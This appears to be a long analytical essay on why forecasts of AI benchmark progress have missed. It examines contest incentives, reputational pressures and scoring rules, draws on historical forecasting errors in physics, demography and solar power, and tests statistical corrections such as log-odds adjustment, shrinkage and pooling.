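Most real contests give prizes to the top-ranked forecasters instead of paying everyone according to their score, and an example from Witkowski and colleagues shows how this changes the incentives. One forecaster thinks an event has an 80% chance of happening, and another thinks it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 95% instead, she wins if it happens, which she thinks has an 80% chance. Exaggerating worsens her expected Brier score by 0.15² = 0.0225 but, by her own estimate, quadruples her chance of winning the prize.

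Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, modelled forecasters who care about both their score and beating a rival, and found that they should typically push their reported probabilities towards 0% or 100%. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (2021) describes the same incentive as a reason for forecasters to make their scores more variable, even if their average score gets worse.

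Some contestants do this deliberately. Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest on the data-science site Kaggle to predict college basketball games, said he had modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries. He then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

A contest can reward risk even if it pays many people. In a Metaculus tournament for forecasting bots, prizes were proportional to the square of the total score, so the top bot, which scored 47% more than the runner-up, won 116% more money. A developer with a guaranteed 2,000 points could roughly double the expected prize by instead taking a 50% chance of 4,000 points and a 50% chance of zero.

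Contests can distort AI forecasts in either direction. When a contest has a single yes-or-no question, the winner is always whoever gave the highest or the lowest probability. Suppose everyone thinks a milestone has a 10% chance of arriving this year. A forecaster who reports nearly 0% will probably beat the honest ones, but may have to share the prize with others who did the same. Reporting 90% will probably lose, but anyone who does it might win alone. If most contestants report nearly 0%, the crowd's median will fall below what its members believe, and an early arrival will look more surprising than it was. The effect is weaker in contests with many questions, because one lucky exaggeration no longer decides the winner.

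Witkowski and colleagues cite a model in which exaggeration makes the simple average of forecasts more accurate than it would be if everyone reported honestly. Honest forecasters all give weight to the same public information, so their average counts it too heavily. Competition pushes forecasters to put more weight on what they know privately. However, modern methods of combining forecasts usually beat the simple average and can make better use of honest reports.

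The organisers could fix the problem with a lottery. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest that chooses its winner without using chance can always make honesty strictly better. There are only finitely many possible winners but infinitely many possible reports, so some changes to a report make no difference to who wins. Their own method uses the scores to set each person's odds. With two forecasters and one event, the chance of winning is

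½ + ½ × (her score − her rival's score),

where each score is 1 minus the Brier score. In the earlier example, the forecaster who believes 80% has a 50.5% chance of winning if she is honest and a 49.4% chance if she reports 95%. With a single event, the less accurate forecaster often wins. A version for many independent events holds a lottery for each and gives the prize to whoever wins the most, which makes the best forecaster increasingly likely to win as the number of events grows.

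The XPT's organisers used a similar idea to recruit participants. According to their call, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, ten people who completed a survey would each win $2,000, and more accurate answers to some questions would improve a person's chances.

Hypermind typically pays forecasters according to a proper scoring rule, so competition for first place is unlikely to explain why its crowd underestimated progress on MATH so badly in 2022. The size of the prizes is a more plausible explanation.

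### How much effort the prizes bought

The Hypermind contest had a prize pool of $30,000 for six questions, one on each of the four benchmarks and two on computing power, or $5,000 a question. With 60 to 70 participants, the average payment per participant was about $80 for each benchmark, or $20 for each of the four yearly deadlines.

The prizes were also larger for later years, rising from $3,000 for all the 2022 forecasts to $12,000 for all the 2025 forecasts. If the organisers split each year's money evenly among the questions, the 2022 forecast for MATH was worth about $8 to the average participant, and the 2025 forecast about $31. A forecaster deciding whether to do more research would care only about how much it would add to her payment. An extra afternoon of research that raised an $8 payment by half would earn her $4.

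The fixed pool also gave participants a reason to keep useful information to themselves, since better forecasts from others would reduce their own share. Lifland complained about this at the time but published his reasoning anyway. Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) tournament offered even less money per question, about $560 ($50,000 across 90 questions).

Small prizes can improve forecasts. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) asked people recruited online to forecast the weather, oil prices, COVID-19 cases and other quantities less than four weeks ahead. Everyone received $5. The researchers told one group that the five people with the best Brier scores would each win $100, and another that five winners would be drawn at random. Each group had more than 400 members, so the prizes averaged little more than a dollar a person. The typical member of the scored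 group was about 0.19 standard deviations more accurate than the typical member of the random-draw group, and spent about 41 minutes on the survey instead of 37.

The study also included 17 superforecasters, who were paid $25 and could win prizes for accuracy. They typically spent 135 minutes and were the most accurate group by the main measure. The researchers didn't assign people to that group at random, so its greater accuracy could reflect skill, effort or both. But $25 is low pay for more than two hours' work, so forecasters with a reputation for accuracy may work hard for reasons other than money.

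Higher pay doesn't guarantee a good forecast. Samotsvety's fee for forecasting the MATH benchmark was roughly 30 times the average Hypermind payment for the same benchmark, but the result still came much earlier than the group had expected. The XPT offered participants $2,000 to $10,000, depending on their engagement and accuracy, for at least three hours a week over 12 to 16 weeks. At the minimum hours, that comes to $42 to $278 an hour.

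Even so, 51% of the experts dropped out of the tournament, against 19% of the superforecasters, according to a reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. One participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics and gradually losing motivation. At that pace, the 36 to 48 hours the organisers asked for would cover only 24 to 32 forecasts. Time pressure may therefore have affected both who stayed and how carefully they answered.

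### Questions that nobody can score in time

A prize can't reward accuracy if the organisers award it before the answer is known. Metaculus's AI tournament included questions that would resolve only after it had paid the prizes, usually because the questions covered more than two years. Forecasts for 2050 or 2100 are much harder to reward. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that ordinary forecasting tournaments don't suit existential risks because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly.

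Forecasts of human extinction are an extreme case, because nobody would be alive to collect a reward if it happened. Suppose a contest paid $100 × (1 − Brier score) for such a forecast. A forecaster who reported a probability of p could collect only if humanity survived, and would then receive 100 × (1 − p²) dollars, which is largest at p = 0. If she cared only about money, she would do best to report zero even if she thought extinction likely. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* discusses whether this could have biased the superforecasters in the XPT downwards, since they were used to contests and markets, and whether the experts might have been protecting their prestige. It adds that most of the money rewarded other things, such as persuasive arguments, forecasts of smaller disasters that might precede extinction, and predictions of what other participants would say.

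Karger and colleagues propose reciprocal scoring, a method that divides skilled forecasters into separate teams and pays each person more the closer her forecast is to the other team's median. If a forecaster expects the other team to work hard and to have no shared bias, her best guess of its median is also her best guess of the truth.

They tested this in the same online experiment, where a third group could win $100 prizes for coming closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. The third group's median forecasts were about as accurate as those of the group scored on actual outcomes, and clearly better than those of the group with random prizes. When the researchers scored people's full ranges, the third group did slightly worse than the group scored on outcomes. The result is encouraging, but the questions were short-term and the panel was accurate, so the experiment couldn't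 show what happens when the panel is badly wrong.

Forecasters who are rewarded for matching each other can all settle on an easy answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and win a prize only if their numbers match. If all three say zero without doing any research, nobody gains by changing her answer alone. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) describes the same weakness in output agreement, a simpler scheme that pays people when their answers match. Karger and colleagues argue that one forecaster known to work hard is enough to solve the problem, as long as the others expect careful research to lead everyone to the same answer, because they then have to do the research to match her.

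A forecaster who disagrees with the group faces a harder choice. In Karger and colleagues' model, she cares about the truth with weight α and about matching the others with weight π. Her best report is

(α × her estimate of the truth + π × her estimate of the others' average) / (α + π).

Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of some AI catastrophe at 20%, expects the other forecasters to average 4%, and gives a prize for matching that average three times as much weight as the truth. Her best report is then 8%, which is a quarter of 20% plus three quarters of 4%.

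Everyone in the tournament could privately believe the probability is 20% and still report 8%, because each wrongly expects the others to report 4%. If they then saw each other's forecasts and revised their own over several rounds, they would report 11%, then about 13%, and eventually approach 20%. But if they cared only about the prize, they would all report 4% and never learn that they all believed 20%.

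When forecasters are scored on how closely they predict another team's median, repeated rounds can't correct an error in what people actually believe. If nearly everyone thinks large jumps in AI ability are impossible, forecasters will score well by predicting a low median for as long as that belief lasts. The organisers may need decades to find out that the median was wrong.

Private information raises a similar problem, because it helps a forecaster predict the other team's forecast only if that team also has it. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) calls output-agreement schemes "disguised guessing games" for this reason. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of discovering a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But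 the prize depends on the team's median, so whoever finds the fact must persuade about half of her teammates. In the XPT, few people changed their minds, even though the organisers paid for persuasion.

The Forecasting Research Institute also found that the participants who best predicted others' views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction. If predicting other people is a sign of good judgement, this is a reason to trust the lower estimates. However, if most participants doubted the risks, sceptics could have predicted the majority's answers just by assuming that others agreed with them.

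### Forecasters who know too much

People who work with unreleased AI systems may know the answer to a forecasting question before it closes. One participant in both Hypermind's contest and the XPT declined to forecast MMLU and other questions after learning GPT-4's result many months before the public did.

One reader argued that a prediction market should welcome inside information because it makes the forecast more accurate. Another replied that betting on information received in confidence would break an obligation to the company that shared it, even if the market's rules allowed it.

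When insiders abstain from forecasting, forecasts of benchmark records are likely to be too low on average. A record can't fall, so an unpublished result can only raise it or leave it unchanged, and insiders who know of a higher score have reason to forecast a higher record. Other insiders know that a company has tried and failed to improve a score, and their absence pushes the average forecast up. But a failed attempt is weaker evidence than a successful one, because another company may still succeed.

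Leaving one person out of a survey barely changes the median forecast. Among 65 forecasters, adding one very high forecast moves the median up by half a place in the ranking. In a betting market, a single insider with enough money could move the price most of the way to the right answer. Confidentiality agreements therefore reduce a market's accuracy more than a survey's, unless many of the people who would be surveyed have also signed them.

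### When one kind of error costs more

Outside a contest, forecasters usually publish a single figure, and people may judge them more harshly for missing in one direction than in the other. Suppose each hour by which a forecast of METR's time horizon turns out too high costs its author an amount a in embarrassment, and each hour by which it turns out too low costs b. Let F be the probability she gives to a result below the figure she publishes. Raising the figure by an hour adds an expected cost of about a × F and saves about b × (1 − F). She should keep raising it until the two are equal, which happens when

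F = b / (a + b).

If looking alarmist hurts a forecaster four times as much as looking slow, F is one fifth and her best report is her 20th percentile. The table applies this to Cotra's January forecast of the longest time horizon at the end of 2026.

| Relative cost of error | Best report | Published figure |
|---|---|---|
| Looking alarmist costs four times as much | 20th percentile | 15 hours |
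| Both cost the same | Median | 24 hours |
| Looking slow costs four times as much | 80th percentile | About 40 hours |

Cotra published all three figures, and this illustration is not a claim about anyone's motives. It shows that forecasters with identical beliefs could publish numbers that differ by a factor of more than two. A well-calibrated forecaster can also seem biased. If she published a figure that she expected results to exceed 80% of the time, they would exceed it that often, and readers who took it for her median would conclude that she underestimates AI.

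When forecasters are penalised more for guessing too high than too low, their published forecasts can rise repeatedly without any surprising news. For example, a forecaster's belief about a benchmark score might follow a bell curve that stays centred on 50% while its standard deviation falls from 20 points to 10 and then to 5 as the deadline approaches. If she publishes her 20th percentile, her forecast rises from 33% to 42% and then to 46%. Someone testing these published figures for underreaction would find that each rise predicts another, even though she was updating correctly.

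A full distribution would reveal that a forecaster had shifted her published figure, unless she had shifted the distribution too. Organisers can also state which figure they want and score it accordingly. Scoring by absolute error encourages forecasters to report their true median, because the penalty is the same for each hour above or below the result.

### Reputation and the consensus

Economists have studied these pressures in their own profession, where forecasters predict growth and inflation every year and soon learn the results. Scharfstein and Stein, in *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990), explain why a capable professional might copy someone else's judgement even when her own differs. In their model, some people are able and others are not, and nobody knows who is which. Able people tend to see the same evidence and so make the same mistakes, while the others make unrelated ones.

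As a hypothetical example, suppose two forecasters each have a 50% chance of being able. Able forecasters receive the same signal, which is right 80% of the time, and the rest guess at random. If observers think both forecasters are reporting honestly, Bayes' rule gives the following probabilities that the second is able.

| Second forecaster's call | Agrees with the first | Disagrees with the first |
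|---|---|---|
| Right | 65% | 53% |
| Wrong | 46% | 13% |

A forecaster's reputation suffers badly if she is wrong alone, but hardly at all if others made the same mistake. Even being right alone helps her less than being right with others, because disagreement between forecasters means that at least one of them is guessing. A forecaster who publishes second therefore protects her reputation by agreeing with the first, whatever she believes. This could apply to AI, where well-informed people watch the same models and benchmarks. If the first prominent forecasts are too low, others have a reason to stay close to them.

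Prendergast and Stole, in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers* (1996), consider people who want to seem quick to learn. Early in their careers, these people exaggerate new information to suggest that they have good information. Later they become reluctant to change course, because a large change would imply that their earlier judgements were poor. On this account, established forecasters would underreact to new information.

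*The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) compares forecasters who want to seem well informed with forecasters competing for first place. If the audience takes their reports at face value, forecasters who want to seem well informed shift their forecasts towards what everyone expected beforehand. If the audience understands their motives, their forecasts become vaguer instead of biased in a particular direction. In a winner-take-all contest, forecasters exaggerate their differences from one another.

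Evidence from economic forecasting shows that incentives matter, but it doesn't support every model of their effects. *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum, 1999) studied twenty years of growth forecasts from the Blue Chip survey of professional economists. The forecasters with the most to gain from publicity, such as independent ones, strayed furthest from the consensus, although the consensus was more accurate than almost any individual. *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters* (Lamont, 2002) found that economists made more unusual and less accurate forecasts as they became older and better established.

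Lamont's result fits the idea that younger people stay near the consensus because they have more to lose. It fits less well with Prendergast and Stole's model, in which the young exaggerate, though a forecast far from the consensus isn't quite the same as an exaggerated response to news. Both studies measure how far forecasts are from the consensus, so they provide little evidence about whether reputation makes people expect too much growth or too little.

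Staying near the consensus can also be good forecasting. *The Copier Line*, a 2026 analysis of ForecastBench, found that 442 of 527 forecasters would have scored better by submitting the market price they had been shown. So similar AI forecasts don't prove that anyone was afraid to disagree. But people who copy add no information, and they all share any error in the price they copied.

### Reasons to predict fast progress

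Leaders of AI companies have an incentive to forecast rapid progress, because such forecasts can attract investors, customers and staff. Todd found their forecasts a little too optimistic. A commercial motive could explain this, but people who already expect fast progress are also more likely to start or join such companies. Leaders also have some reasons to be cautious, since a dramatic forecast can bring calls for regulation and investors may remember a missed target. And because leaders see unreleased models, outsiders who automatically discount their forecasts may miss useful information.

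Writers known for short timelines may feel a similar pull. An early date attracts more attention than a late one, and readers who came for a dramatic forecast may lose interest if it becomes ordinary. Laster and colleagues' findings about publicity suggest that this could affect what forecasters publish. But the AI Futures Project, whose best-known work has 2027 in its title, moved its dates later during 2025, which is the strongest evidence that the pull alone doesn't determine forecasts. Forecasters who take pride in changing their minds publicly may even have a reason to revise too often.

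Someone worried about dangerous AI may also have a good reason to emphasise an early date. If preparing a year too late would be four times as bad as preparing a year too early, she should plan for the date by which she thinks AI has a 20% chance of arriving. This doesn't require her to exaggerate, and it will mislead readers only if they mistake the planning date for her median forecast.

### Little evidence from AI forecasters

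Hardly anyone has tested these explanations on people who forecast AI. The economists' studies used years of forecasts and outcomes from the same people, while most AI forecasters have only a few resolved questions. Karger and colleagues' experiment used random assignment, but its participants weren't AI specialists and its questions weren't about AI. The XPT scored short-range questions by their outcomes and long-range ones by reciprocal scoring, so comparing the two can't separate the effect of the scoring rule from that of the time horizon.

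Most of the forecasters behind the early misses probably believed what they reported. Fear of looking alarmist is unlikely to have caused the error on MATH, because Hypermind's participants earned more for being accurate and the crowd's average forecast didn't carry anyone's name. Low effort is still a possible cause, but Samotsvety's well-paid forecast had the same fault.

A better test of how publishing under a real name affects forecasts would randomly assign AI specialists to forecast publicly or anonymously, with the same payment for accuracy. If concern for their reputation makes them cautious, the anonymous group should predict higher scores and earlier dates. If publicity encourages them to exaggerate, the anonymous group should predict lower scores and later dates. The two pressures could cancel out in the averages, so the researchers would need to compare public and anonymous forecasts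 separately for company staff, academics and independent writers.

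## Whether past misses should shift the next forecast

A forecaster whose last predictions were too low could raise the next one by the size of her past error. Few AI forecasters have a record long enough to test whether this works. Physicists, demographers and energy analysts do, and some of them repeated the same mistake for decades.

### Error bars in physics

Physicists attach an error bar to each measurement to show how far off it might be. Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, studied past measurements of quantities such as the speed of light and found that physicists had consistently made their error bars too short. One of their measures was the surprise index, the share of true values that fall outside a 98% interval. This share should be 2%, but for 306 estimates of particle properties it was 7%, according to the blog Overcoming Bias. In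 seven smaller sets of measurements it ranged from 7% to 57%.

Physicists also publish recommended values, with error bars that are supposed to allow for every source of error. *Cognitive Challenges in Estimating Uncertainty* (2008), a draft CCSP report for the US government, notes that the error bar on the recommended speed of light missed today's value for about 25 years in the early twentieth century. Error bars of that kind should miss about a third of the time, so this miss is notable only for how long it lasted.

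Jeng's *A selected history of expectation bias in physics* describes a likely cause. Experimenters tend to check surprising results more carefully than expected ones, so new measurements cluster around old ones until the accepted value jumps. In 1915 Einstein and de Haas measured a magnetic property of the electron that they expected to equal 1, and got 1.02 ± 0.10. The correct value is about 2. The American physicist Barnett had independently measured 2.0 and 2.3, but after hearing of their result he repeated his experiments and reported a value between 1.1 and 1.4.

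Some scientists knew about the short error bars long before 1986. In 1961 Youden, in *Systematic errors in physical constants*, complained that when two laboratories measured the same constant, their results almost always differed by a large multiple of the errors they had claimed. Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, tested how well error bars matched real disagreements in 41,000 measurements from several sciences. He expressed the gap between two measurements, x₁ and x₂, in units of their combined error,

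z = |x₁ − x₂| / √(u₁² + u₂²),

where u₁ and u₂ are the stated errors. Measurements of 80 ± 3 and 100 ± 4, for example, give z = 20/5 = 4. If the error bars are right and the errors follow a bell curve, z should exceed 2 for about 5% of pairs. For seven fundamental constants, it did so for 22%. A range that covered 95% of the disagreements would have been 3.7 times as wide as the usual one, and measurements made since 2000 were no better.

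Six leading national laboratories had come close to estimating uncertainty realistically for standards of length, mass and similar quantities. But their chemical analyses still disagreed far too often, so doing this well in one kind of work did not automatically carry over to another.

Bailey also examined studies in which many laboratories measured the same sample without knowing each other's results. These results disagreed even more often, with z above 2 for 35% of pairs. The samples and methods were different, but he thinks knowing the expected answer can hide disagreement. AI forecasters who see the crowd's median before they answer may likewise agree more closely than their evidence justifies.

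This history gives physicists a reason to widen their error bars, but not to move a central value up or down, because the true value could lie on either side.

### Limits to life expectancy

Demographers erred in a clear direction by setting limits on life expectancy that were too low. In 1928 Louis Dublin estimated the lowest death rate that each age group could reach with the knowledge of his time, and concluded that life expectancy would go no higher than 64.75 years. American life expectancy was then about 57. Non-Maori women in New Zealand had already passed Dublin's limit in 1921, but he had no data from there.

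Oeppen and Vaupel (2002) found in *Broken Limits to Life Expectancy* that life expectancy passed the ceilings experts published between 1928 and 1990 an average of five years after publication. One team argued in 1990 that, without a breakthrough in slowing ageing, people aged 50 could not expect to live more than 35 further years. Japanese women passed that mark in 1996. Over 160 years, women's life expectancy in the country where it was highest rose by almost three months a year, from just over 45 years in Sweden in 1840 to almost 85 in Japan.

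The experts had counted only the gains they could foresee. Steinhardt's list of ways to improve MATH scores fell short for a similar reason. Government forecasters were cautious too. In 1999, the US Social Security Administration predicted a life expectancy of 83.9 years for American women in 2070, while Oeppen and Vaupel expected between 92.5 and 101.5 years if record life expectancy kept rising at the same pace.

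Forecasters set limits on life expectancy too low for at least sixty years, and demographers disagree about whether forecasts now err in the other direction. Roser (2020), in *The rise of maximum life expectancy*, still describes record life expectancy as rising in very nearly a straight line. But *Will life expectancy increase indefinitely by three months every year?*, a reply to Oeppen and Vaupel, argues that the pace has varied. Gains came faster while medicine was defeating infectious diseases than they did later, when they came from treating heart disease. Demographers have also questioned some early records, including New Zealand's, because its non-Maori population was small and consisted of unusually healthy immigrants or their families. If gains have slowed permanently, raising today's forecasts to correct for past underestimates will make them too high.

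### Solar power at the International Energy Agency

The International Energy Agency (IEA) publishes scenarios for the world's energy supply each year in its World Energy Outlook. pv magazine's *IEA’s World Energy Outlook systemically underestimates solar PV development* (2025) describes a study of every outlook from 1993 to 2022, which found that even the most ambitious scenarios greatly underestimated solar power.

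*A quick investigation of solar PV projections in the International Energy Agency's World Energy Outlook* attributes the error to the agency's habit of updating its starting point each year to match actual installations, but then assuming that annual installations would stay at that level. In the agency's main 2018 scenario, annual installations even fell steadily until 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018).

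In an invented example, installations rise by 30% a year, but each forecast assumes they will stay flat. The forecast for next year is too low by a factor of 1.3, the one for five years ahead by a factor of 3.7, and the one for ten years ahead by a factor of almost 14. Raising every forecast by 30% would correct only the first, so the forecaster would need to change the growth rate she assumes.

The agency also revised its forecasts of all renewable power upward. In 2020 it expected the world to add 1,092 gigawatts between 2022 and 2026. A year later it expected 1,496, and in 2022 it raised the forecast by another 424, as Carbon Brief's *IEA’s renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after ‘largest ever’ revision* (2022) reports. These forecasts cover the same five years, so the changes are true revisions. The pandemic may partly explain why the first forecast was low. Carbon Brief's *‘Exceptional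 new normal’* (2021) notes that the agency had expected Covid-19 to hit installations hard, but the damage was mostly limited to one quarter.

The International Energy Agency's reliance on existing policies can't fully explain why its solar outlook has been too low. According to a critic in pv magazine's *Has the International Energy Agency finally improved at forecasting solar growth* (2020), the agency defends the outlook by saying it isn't a forecast. A scenario based on existing policies will be too low whenever governments keep adding support for solar power. But the research firm BloombergNEF does make forecasts, and its figures were also close to or well below the actual ones almost every time, according to PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions*.

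The same 2020 article in pv magazine credits the agency with beginning to take solar seriously in its 2019 report, after more than two decades of low projections. The agency has since returned to projecting flat annual additions, but at a much higher level. TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035* reports that the agency expected almost 600 gigawatts of new solar power in 2025. A flat projection could be right this time, because rapid growth has to end at some point, and no one can infer when from the mistake in the earlier outlooks.

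### Why the famous cases mislead

People remember these three fields because the errors were persistent. If a hundred fields each had five independent forecasts from unbiased experts, about six would have all five errors in the same direction by chance. Anyone looking for persistent errors would find those six.

The IEA's projections of total energy demand are less famous than its misses, but pv magazine reports that they were largely accurate. The XPT's less famous forecasts for hydrogen and carbon capture were too high. The three histories therefore show that experts can repeat a mistake for decades, even after critics point it out, but not how common this is. They are a poor basis for assuming that AI forecasts will continue to be too low.

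### Adding the 2022 error to the 2025 forecasts

Correcting AI benchmark forecasts by adding the percentage points by which earlier ones fell short doesn't work, because the result can exceed 100%. The Hypermind crowd's 2022 forecasts were too low by 37.6 points on MATH and about 11 on MMLU, an average of 24. Adding 24 points to the AI Digest survey's median of 88% for SWE-bench Verified would give 112%.

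A forecaster can add any amount to the log-odds of a predicted score without pushing the score past 100%. The odds of a proportion p are p/(1 − p), and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. A score of 50% has odds of 1 and log-odds of 0, while a score of 20% has odds of one quarter and log-odds of −1.39. A given step in log-odds changes a score less when the score is already close to 0% or 100%.

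On MATH, the forecast was 12.7% (log-odds of −1.93) and the result was 50.3% (log-odds of 0.01), a miss of 1.94. On MMLU, the forecast was 57.1% and the result was about 68%, a miss of 0.47 in log-odds. The average miss is 1.2. Adding 1.2 to a forecast's log-odds multiplies its odds by about 3.3, which turns 10% into 27%, 50% into 77% and 90% into 97%.

The table adds 1.2 to the survey's medians for the end of 2025. It leaves out RE-Bench, whose scores aren't percentages. Errors are in percentage points.

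| Benchmark | Median forecast | After the correction | Result | Original error | Corrected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 62% | 84% | 82% | 20 | 2 |
| OSWorld | 60% | 83% | 72.6% | 13 | 11 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 96% | 80.9% | 7 | 15 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 69% | 40.7% | 1 | 28 |
| Average | | | | 10 | 14 |

The correction nearly eliminates the error on Cybench but raises the average error by about 40%. On FrontierMath, it turns an almost perfect forecast into the worst of the four.

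This is a hard test, because both the forecasters and the benchmarks had changed. The 2022 errors came from a paid crowd that thought a sudden jump unlikely. The 2025 forecasts came from volunteers who already expected fast progress, and many of them probably knew how badly earlier forecasters had done on MATH. If they had already raised their forecasts for that reason, the correction adjusted for the same errors a second time.

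The FrontierMath forecasts show how new evidence can make a correction unnecessary. Before OpenAI announced o3's score, the median forecast was about 11%, and the correction would have improved it by raising it to 29%. After the announcement, the median was already too high at about 51%, and the correction would have raised it to 78%. An Epoch AI writer made a similar mistake without using a formula. In May 2025 he expected the FrontierMath score to clearly exceed 50% by the end of the year and thought 75% was a reasonable forecast. He later concluded that he had updated too much on o3's result.

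The correction works better when the crowd and the benchmark stay the same. In July 2022, Hypermind's median forecast for MMLU in June 2023 was 72.5%, and the actual score was 86.4%. Adding 1.2 to the forecast's log-odds gives 90%, while adding only the crowd's earlier miss on MMLU, 0.47, gives 81%. Both are closer to the actual score than the original forecast was. This is one case, chosen because the crowd is known to have missed again, but it fits the idea that a correction is more reliable for the forecasters whose errors produced it.

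### Correcting for part of the error

A past miss is partly bias and partly luck, and only the bias should carry over. Suppose forecasters' true biases vary around zero with variance B², and luck gives the average of someone's past misses a further variance of L². If both follow bell curves, the best estimate of her bias is

average past miss × B² / (B² + L²).

The fraction is close to 1 when luck matters little and close to 0 when biases are usually small.

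To apply this to the 2022 forecasts, suppose biases have a standard deviation of 0.5 in log-odds and luck adds a standard deviation of 1 to each result. If the luck on MATH and MMLU has a correlation of 0.5, the average of the two misses has a luck variance of 0.75. Bias then accounts for 0.25/(0.25 + 0.75), or one quarter, of the variance in the average miss, so the correction shrinks from 1.2 to 0.3. Applying the smaller correction to the four 2025 medians would have cut the average error from 10.1 points to 8.9.

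Those standard deviations are guesses, and different ones could double the correction or remove most of it. The exact figure matters little, though, because even the best single correction (about 0.57, just under half the full correction) would have reduced the average error only to 8.3 points, and nobody could have known it in advance. The remaining error comes from misses that differed between benchmarks. For example, a forecaster who had used out-of-date figures for Cybench needed newer ones, and one who had ignored the faulty problems in SWE-bench Verified needed to lower her forecast.

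### Widening the range

Widening a range protects a forecaster who knows that she makes large errors but can't predict their direction. Shlyakhter (1994) proposed basing the wider range on the sizes of past errors. He measured how often large errors had occurred in physics, population projections and American energy forecasts, and used those records to give more probability to extreme outcomes.

When a forecaster widens her range for an AI benchmark, most of the added probability should go to higher scores. Suppose she had kept the Hypermind crowd's median of 12.7% for MATH and widened her range equally in both directions on the log-odds scale until the actual result fell at her 95th percentile. Her 90% range would have run from about 2% to 50%. The record was already about 7% and couldn't fall, so scores below that were impossible. She should have moved the probability she gave them to scores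 above the record, with some of it going to scores of 50% or more.

Making ranges too wide, however, gives readers less information. The AI Digest respondents' 80% ranges contained the result 87% of the time on both RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, as Epoch AI reports, but only 70% on Cybench and 58% for company revenue. Widening every range by the same factor would have helped with revenue but made the ranges that were already wide enough less informative.

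### Starting from a simple rule

The Forecasting Research Institute found that individual superforecasters and experts in the XPT failed to beat either of two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Both groups still did far better than educated members of the public, and the median participant scored 1.82 standard deviations above the public sample.

The rules did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. The result is not a good reason to predict no change in AI. If the AI Digest respondents had predicted that scores would stay where they were at the start of the survey, their average error on the four percentage-scored benchmarks would have been about 40 points, four times their actual error.

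Extending the trend is more promising for AI, and it would have corrected the IEA's main error. But forecasters still have to decide which trend to extend. METR's time horizon doubled about every 207 days between 2019 and early 2025, while Kokotajlo estimated in April 2026 that it was doubling every four months. The faster trend gives a time horizon 2.4 times as long as the slower one after one year, and about 13 times as long after three. A new benchmark may have no trend to extend. FrontierMath was about a month old when OpenAI announced o3's score.

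A trend is most useful as a default that forecasters must justify departing from. This rule would have required the AI Digest respondents who gave low forecasts for Cybench to explain why they expected progress to slow. It would have improved the revenue forecasts less, because actual growth was well above even the high end of what respondents extrapolated.

### Pooling forecasts and updating often

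Pooling was the most effective remedy the XPT tested. The median of participants' forecasts was more accurate than individual forecasts by about one standard deviation. However, the Forecasting Research Institute found only weak evidence that the pooled forecasts beat the no-change rule, and no evidence that they beat trend extrapolation.

Pooling forecasts can't remove an error that the forecasters share. If any two forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging the forecasts of a very large crowd makes the typical error only 29% smaller than a single forecaster's. Pooling could do little for the Hypermind crowd if nearly all its members had ruled out a jump on MATH. Adding people who use different methods or information, such as trend extrapolation or detailed knowledge of new models, should help more than adding people who reason the same way.

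Frequent updating is another common recommendation. Atanasov and colleagues (2020) studied a four-year geopolitical forecasting tournament and found that the most accurate forecasters made frequent, small revisions. Less skilled forecasters tended to repeat their first answer or make rare, large revisions. This doesn't prove that making smaller revisions improves accuracy. Someone whose first forecast is good needs only small revisions, and people who check the news often may be better forecasters for other reasons.

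The advice to check frequently suits AI forecasting better than the advice to revise in small steps. A forecaster who had returned to the Cybench question could have found the newer score that the survey's organisers missed. But each revision should be as large as the news warrants, and important AI news sometimes arrives all at once. When one paper raised the record on MATH from about 7% to 50%, a small revision would have been a mistake.

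### From next year's score to a distant date

A short-range miss matters most for a timeline if it shows that progress is faster than the forecaster assumed. Suppose a forecaster thinks a milestone requires ten doublings of the time horizon, at one every six months, so she expects it in 60 months. After a year she has seen three doublings instead of the two she expected. How much this changes her date depends on what caused the extra doubling.

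| Explanation of the extra doubling | Doublings left | Months per doubling | Total wait from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress is faster than she thought | 7 | 4 | 40 months |
| One lucky advance | 7 | 6 | 54 months |
| The test became easier for AI, with no wider gain | 8 | 6 | 60 months |

The same miss can therefore bring her date forward by 20 months, six months or not at all, depending on the explanation. If she thinks the three explanations are equally likely, she should cut her expected wait by just under nine months. A long run of misses makes the faster rate more plausible. A forecaster who dismisses every miss as luck and keeps a distant date will repeat the IEA's mistake of updating the starting point each year but never the growth rate.

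A forecaster may be much less certain about how far AI still has to go than about how fast it is progressing. If a milestone could require ten to twenty doublings, at four months each, the wait could be 40 to 80 months. A year of faster benchmark progress gives her little evidence about how many doublings are needed.

In August 2026, Cotra judged that AI was reaching the milestones in her January forecast 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Applying that speedup to every date would shorten a ten-year wait to between 6.7 and 7.7 years. Cotra declined to raise her probabilities for full automation of AI research this mechanically. She explained on Planned Obsolescence that she had chosen her milestones partly because they were easy to specify, and that such tasks are disproportionately easy for AI. Early success on them is therefore weaker evidence about research, where deciding what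 to do is often part of the work.

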